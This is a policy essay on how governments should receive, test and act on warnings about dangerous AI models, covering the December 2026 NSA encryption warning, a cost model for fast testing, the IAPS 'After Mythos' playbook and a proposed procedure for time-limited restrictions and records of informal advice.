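Some warnings are hard to classify by urgency. On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately told the government about new weaknesses in some current encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies announced that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages could be true. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and replacing encryption takes years, so the work can be urgent even if the harm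 is distant.

The public found this hard to follow. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the newer encryption the NSA was recommending. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. On 5 December, OpenAI, Anthropic and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm people. The companies had told the government in private, but nobody had made sure the public got one clear explanation. One office should write the public summary of a finding, and the other agencies should refer to it.

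### What is a fast test worth?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much officials gain from quick verification. Suppose someone reports that an AI model on sale is dangerous, and the report is true with probability p. If it is true, doing nothing causes losses of h a day. Restricting the model causes losses of c a day, whether or not the report is true. While a test runs, officials should restrict the model if p × h is greater than c.

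Suppose p is 0.2, h is 10 and c is 1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 2 a day, compared with 1 a day for restricting the model, so officials should restrict it. Restricting it for 30 days without testing loses 30. If officials run a three-day test, they lose 3 during the test, and there is a one in five chance that the report proves true and they keep the restriction for the other 27 days. The expected loss is therefore 3 + 0.2 × 27 = 8.4. With a 20-day test, it is 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22.

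Each extra day of testing adds 0.8 to the expected loss, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the day's restriction was unnecessary. The three-day test therefore reduces the expected loss by 21.6 compared with not testing, while the 20-day test reduces it by only 8.

If p is 0.05, doing nothing has an expected loss of only 0.5 a day, so officials should leave the model on sale during the test and restrict it only if the report proves true. Fast tests are still much better than slow ones.

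| Length of test | Expected cost over 30 days if p = 0.2 | Expected cost over 30 days if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 days | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 days | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 days | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| No test | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The trade-off is different for a model that is not yet on sale, and an early report can be worth more than a fast test. In the biological case, holding the model back during the five weeks before release would have almost no downside, and five weeks is long enough for even a slow test.

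In the model, tests are always right. If a three-day test missed one real danger in five, its expected loss would rise to about 18, compared with 14 for a ten-day test that made no errors. Officials would do better to wait for the slower result.

It also treats harm as something that builds up each day and stops when officials act. But a pathogen would keep spreading after a developer withdrew the model that helped to design it. If a developer lets anyone download a model, a later restriction can't recover the copies. When harm is irreversible, a restriction can make sense even if the report is probably wrong.

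The model also leaves out political pressure. Officials have to estimate p, h and c, and those who dislike a company may choose a high p, while those who favor it may exaggerate the cost of a restriction. The model assumes that officials lift the restriction as soon as a test clears the product, but a minister who has publicly called the product dangerous may be reluctant to do that.

### The playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

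The main published plan for the American body is Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a ten-part playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They wrote it while the White House was still considering how to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. The plan would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. The 2024 clearinghouse memo had chosen the export control agency for a similar role.

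ODNI would collect secret intelligence about threats, and CAISI would contribute companies' reports and outside evaluations. ODNI would then send warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry, at whatever level of secrecy each could handle. It would also list signs that models were approaching dangerous capabilities and link them to responses, such as tighter export controls. Agreeing on responses beforehand would reduce the influence of people who call the leader when a decision is due.

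Rosen and Covino would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and at least $84 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on AISI. They also want CAISI to negotiate access to models that companies use internally. Its existing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release.

For emergencies, the playbook proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government has already vetted and cleared. A Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) could call on them once an incident passed a set level of severity. According to an earlier IAPS report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, days matter in a crisis, but federal hiring typically takes months, and most of the relevant experts work outside government.

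Part of this idea is already policy. In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump told the federal personnel office to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a similar pool of outside experts, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Mahmood (2026) had called for a part-time reserve of technologists and a special way to hire AI experts in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

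A reserve could also make personal advice safer. A president who trusts a particular scientist could have her vetted and her financial interests recorded before a crisis. But IAPS lists conflict-of-interest restrictions among the causes of slow hiring, and Mahmood complains about rules that make recruits sell their investments. Relaxing these rules for everyone would let someone with shares in one developer judge a warning about another. The government would do better to agree in advance which companies each expert may not advise on.

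The emergency council has a more basic problem. It needs agreed severity levels, which the federal agencies have left for future work. Even with agreed levels, a dangerous test result might not count as an "incident". The compulsory reporting scheme in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) has a similar gap, because it applies only after a model is in use. Under either plan, the biological finding could fall outside the emergency rules until somebody used the model to cause harm.

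Since Rosen and Covino proposed ODNI as the fusion point, Clayton, who runs ODNI, has become AI czar. If ODNI took on that role, he would take his own office's findings to the president, who would need someone else to question them. The Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton also leads, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

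Industry could do some of the work. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a group might agree on common forms and test methods sooner than Congress could. But it shouldn't decide whether a warning about one of its members justifies a restriction.

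### A combined procedure

The playbook does not say how long officials may restrict a model or how its developer can respond. A fuller procedure would cover both, along with the failures that delayed or distorted earlier warnings.

Reports would go to one intake point staffed around the clock, unlike the inbox that received the Medicare report. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five staff, which would cost roughly $2.7 million a year at the per-person cost in the 2024 clearinghouse proposal. Executives will still call officials they know, as Amazon's chief executive did about Fable 5. They should be free to do so, as long as the official who takes the call passes the warning to the intake point within an hour.

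The intake point would send a copy of the report to a second office that doesn't answer to the same minister, such as the legislature's audit office. Because involving a second office increases the risk of a leak, the copy could leave out the method and give only the model's name, the type of danger and the time the report arrived. That would be enough for the second office to ask later what happened to the report.

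Within about six hours, a specialist on call would estimate how likely the report is to be true, how bad the harm could be and how long a test would take. Officials may defend a hurried estimate that turns out to be wrong because they have already acted on it. To reduce this risk, the specialist would give a range, such as "between 5 and 30 per cent", and different people would run the test. The adviser would tell the leader the whole range.

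If the danger seemed serious enough, officials could restrict the model for seven days. The restriction would then end unless a senior official renewed it in writing and explained what the tests had found so far. Governments often renew temporary measures out of habit, so after 30 days the decision should pass to a court or another independent body. A restriction could expire while the danger remained, but the official would have a week's notice to renew it.

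American officials would need a new law to do this openly, because Executive Order 14409 does not give them the power. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build reporting channels and flexible legal powers before they need them. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible. That is believable for reporting, but less so for a power to suspend a product, which would worry investors and customers even if officials never used it.

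Each restriction would come with a written reason of about a page, naming the person who decided, describing the evidence, and stating what test result would end the restriction. Officials may object that writing wastes time in an emergency, but a page needn't take long, as the Suez assessment showed, and in the most urgent cases it could follow within a day of the order. They may also object that it gives the company's lawyers something to attack. The lawyers may well use it, but a government that can suspend a company's product should expect to defend its decision.

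The developer would then have two days to reply, while the restriction stayed in force. Because developers have reason to play down a danger, the body would ask someone with no stake in the result to repeat any test the reply depended on. In October, the Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan reported. A chance to reply may also encourage companies to report early, because they would know they could answer the government's conclusions.

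Talks between companies and officials are not enough by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" before the statements of 5 December, according to Caputo and colleagues. Both sides had an interest in calming the public, and outsiders had little evidence to check their claims against. Anthropic had handled its theoretical result better by sending it to outside cryptographers as well as the government before publication.

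### What if the leader listens to someone else?

The last part of the procedure is a record of any advice the leader receives through other channels. Leaders will consult people they trust regardless of the rules, as The Spectator argued in reply to Snow in 1962. Horizon describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift. David Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the June executive order after leaving his post as AI czar. A ban on outside advice would probably fail, and it could also keep a good warning from reaching the leader.

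A more modest rule would require only a record of outside advice. Whenever someone outside the channel advised the leader on a pending finding, the leader's staff would note who the person was, when the conversation took place, what facts the person claimed and what financial interests the person had. The staff would send any technical claim to the central body for testing. The rule would not cover general conversations about AI policy.

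Some advisers would be less frank if they knew staff were taking notes. Keeping the notes confidential for several years would help, although an auditor should be able to read them sooner. A leader could also not tell the staff about a call. The written reason offers some protection because it has to describe the evidence. If a decision depended on a private call, that evidence might look too weak to explain it, and the second office could ask why.

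None of this would stop a leader determined to ignore the body, and Nixon abolished his science committee. But many leaders use informal advice because it is quick and familiar, and a government can make the body familiar too. Hersman recommends exercises in which officials and AI companies practise responding to an imagined crisis. If the leader and their closest advisers took part, they would already know the specialists by name when they had to call them at a weekend.
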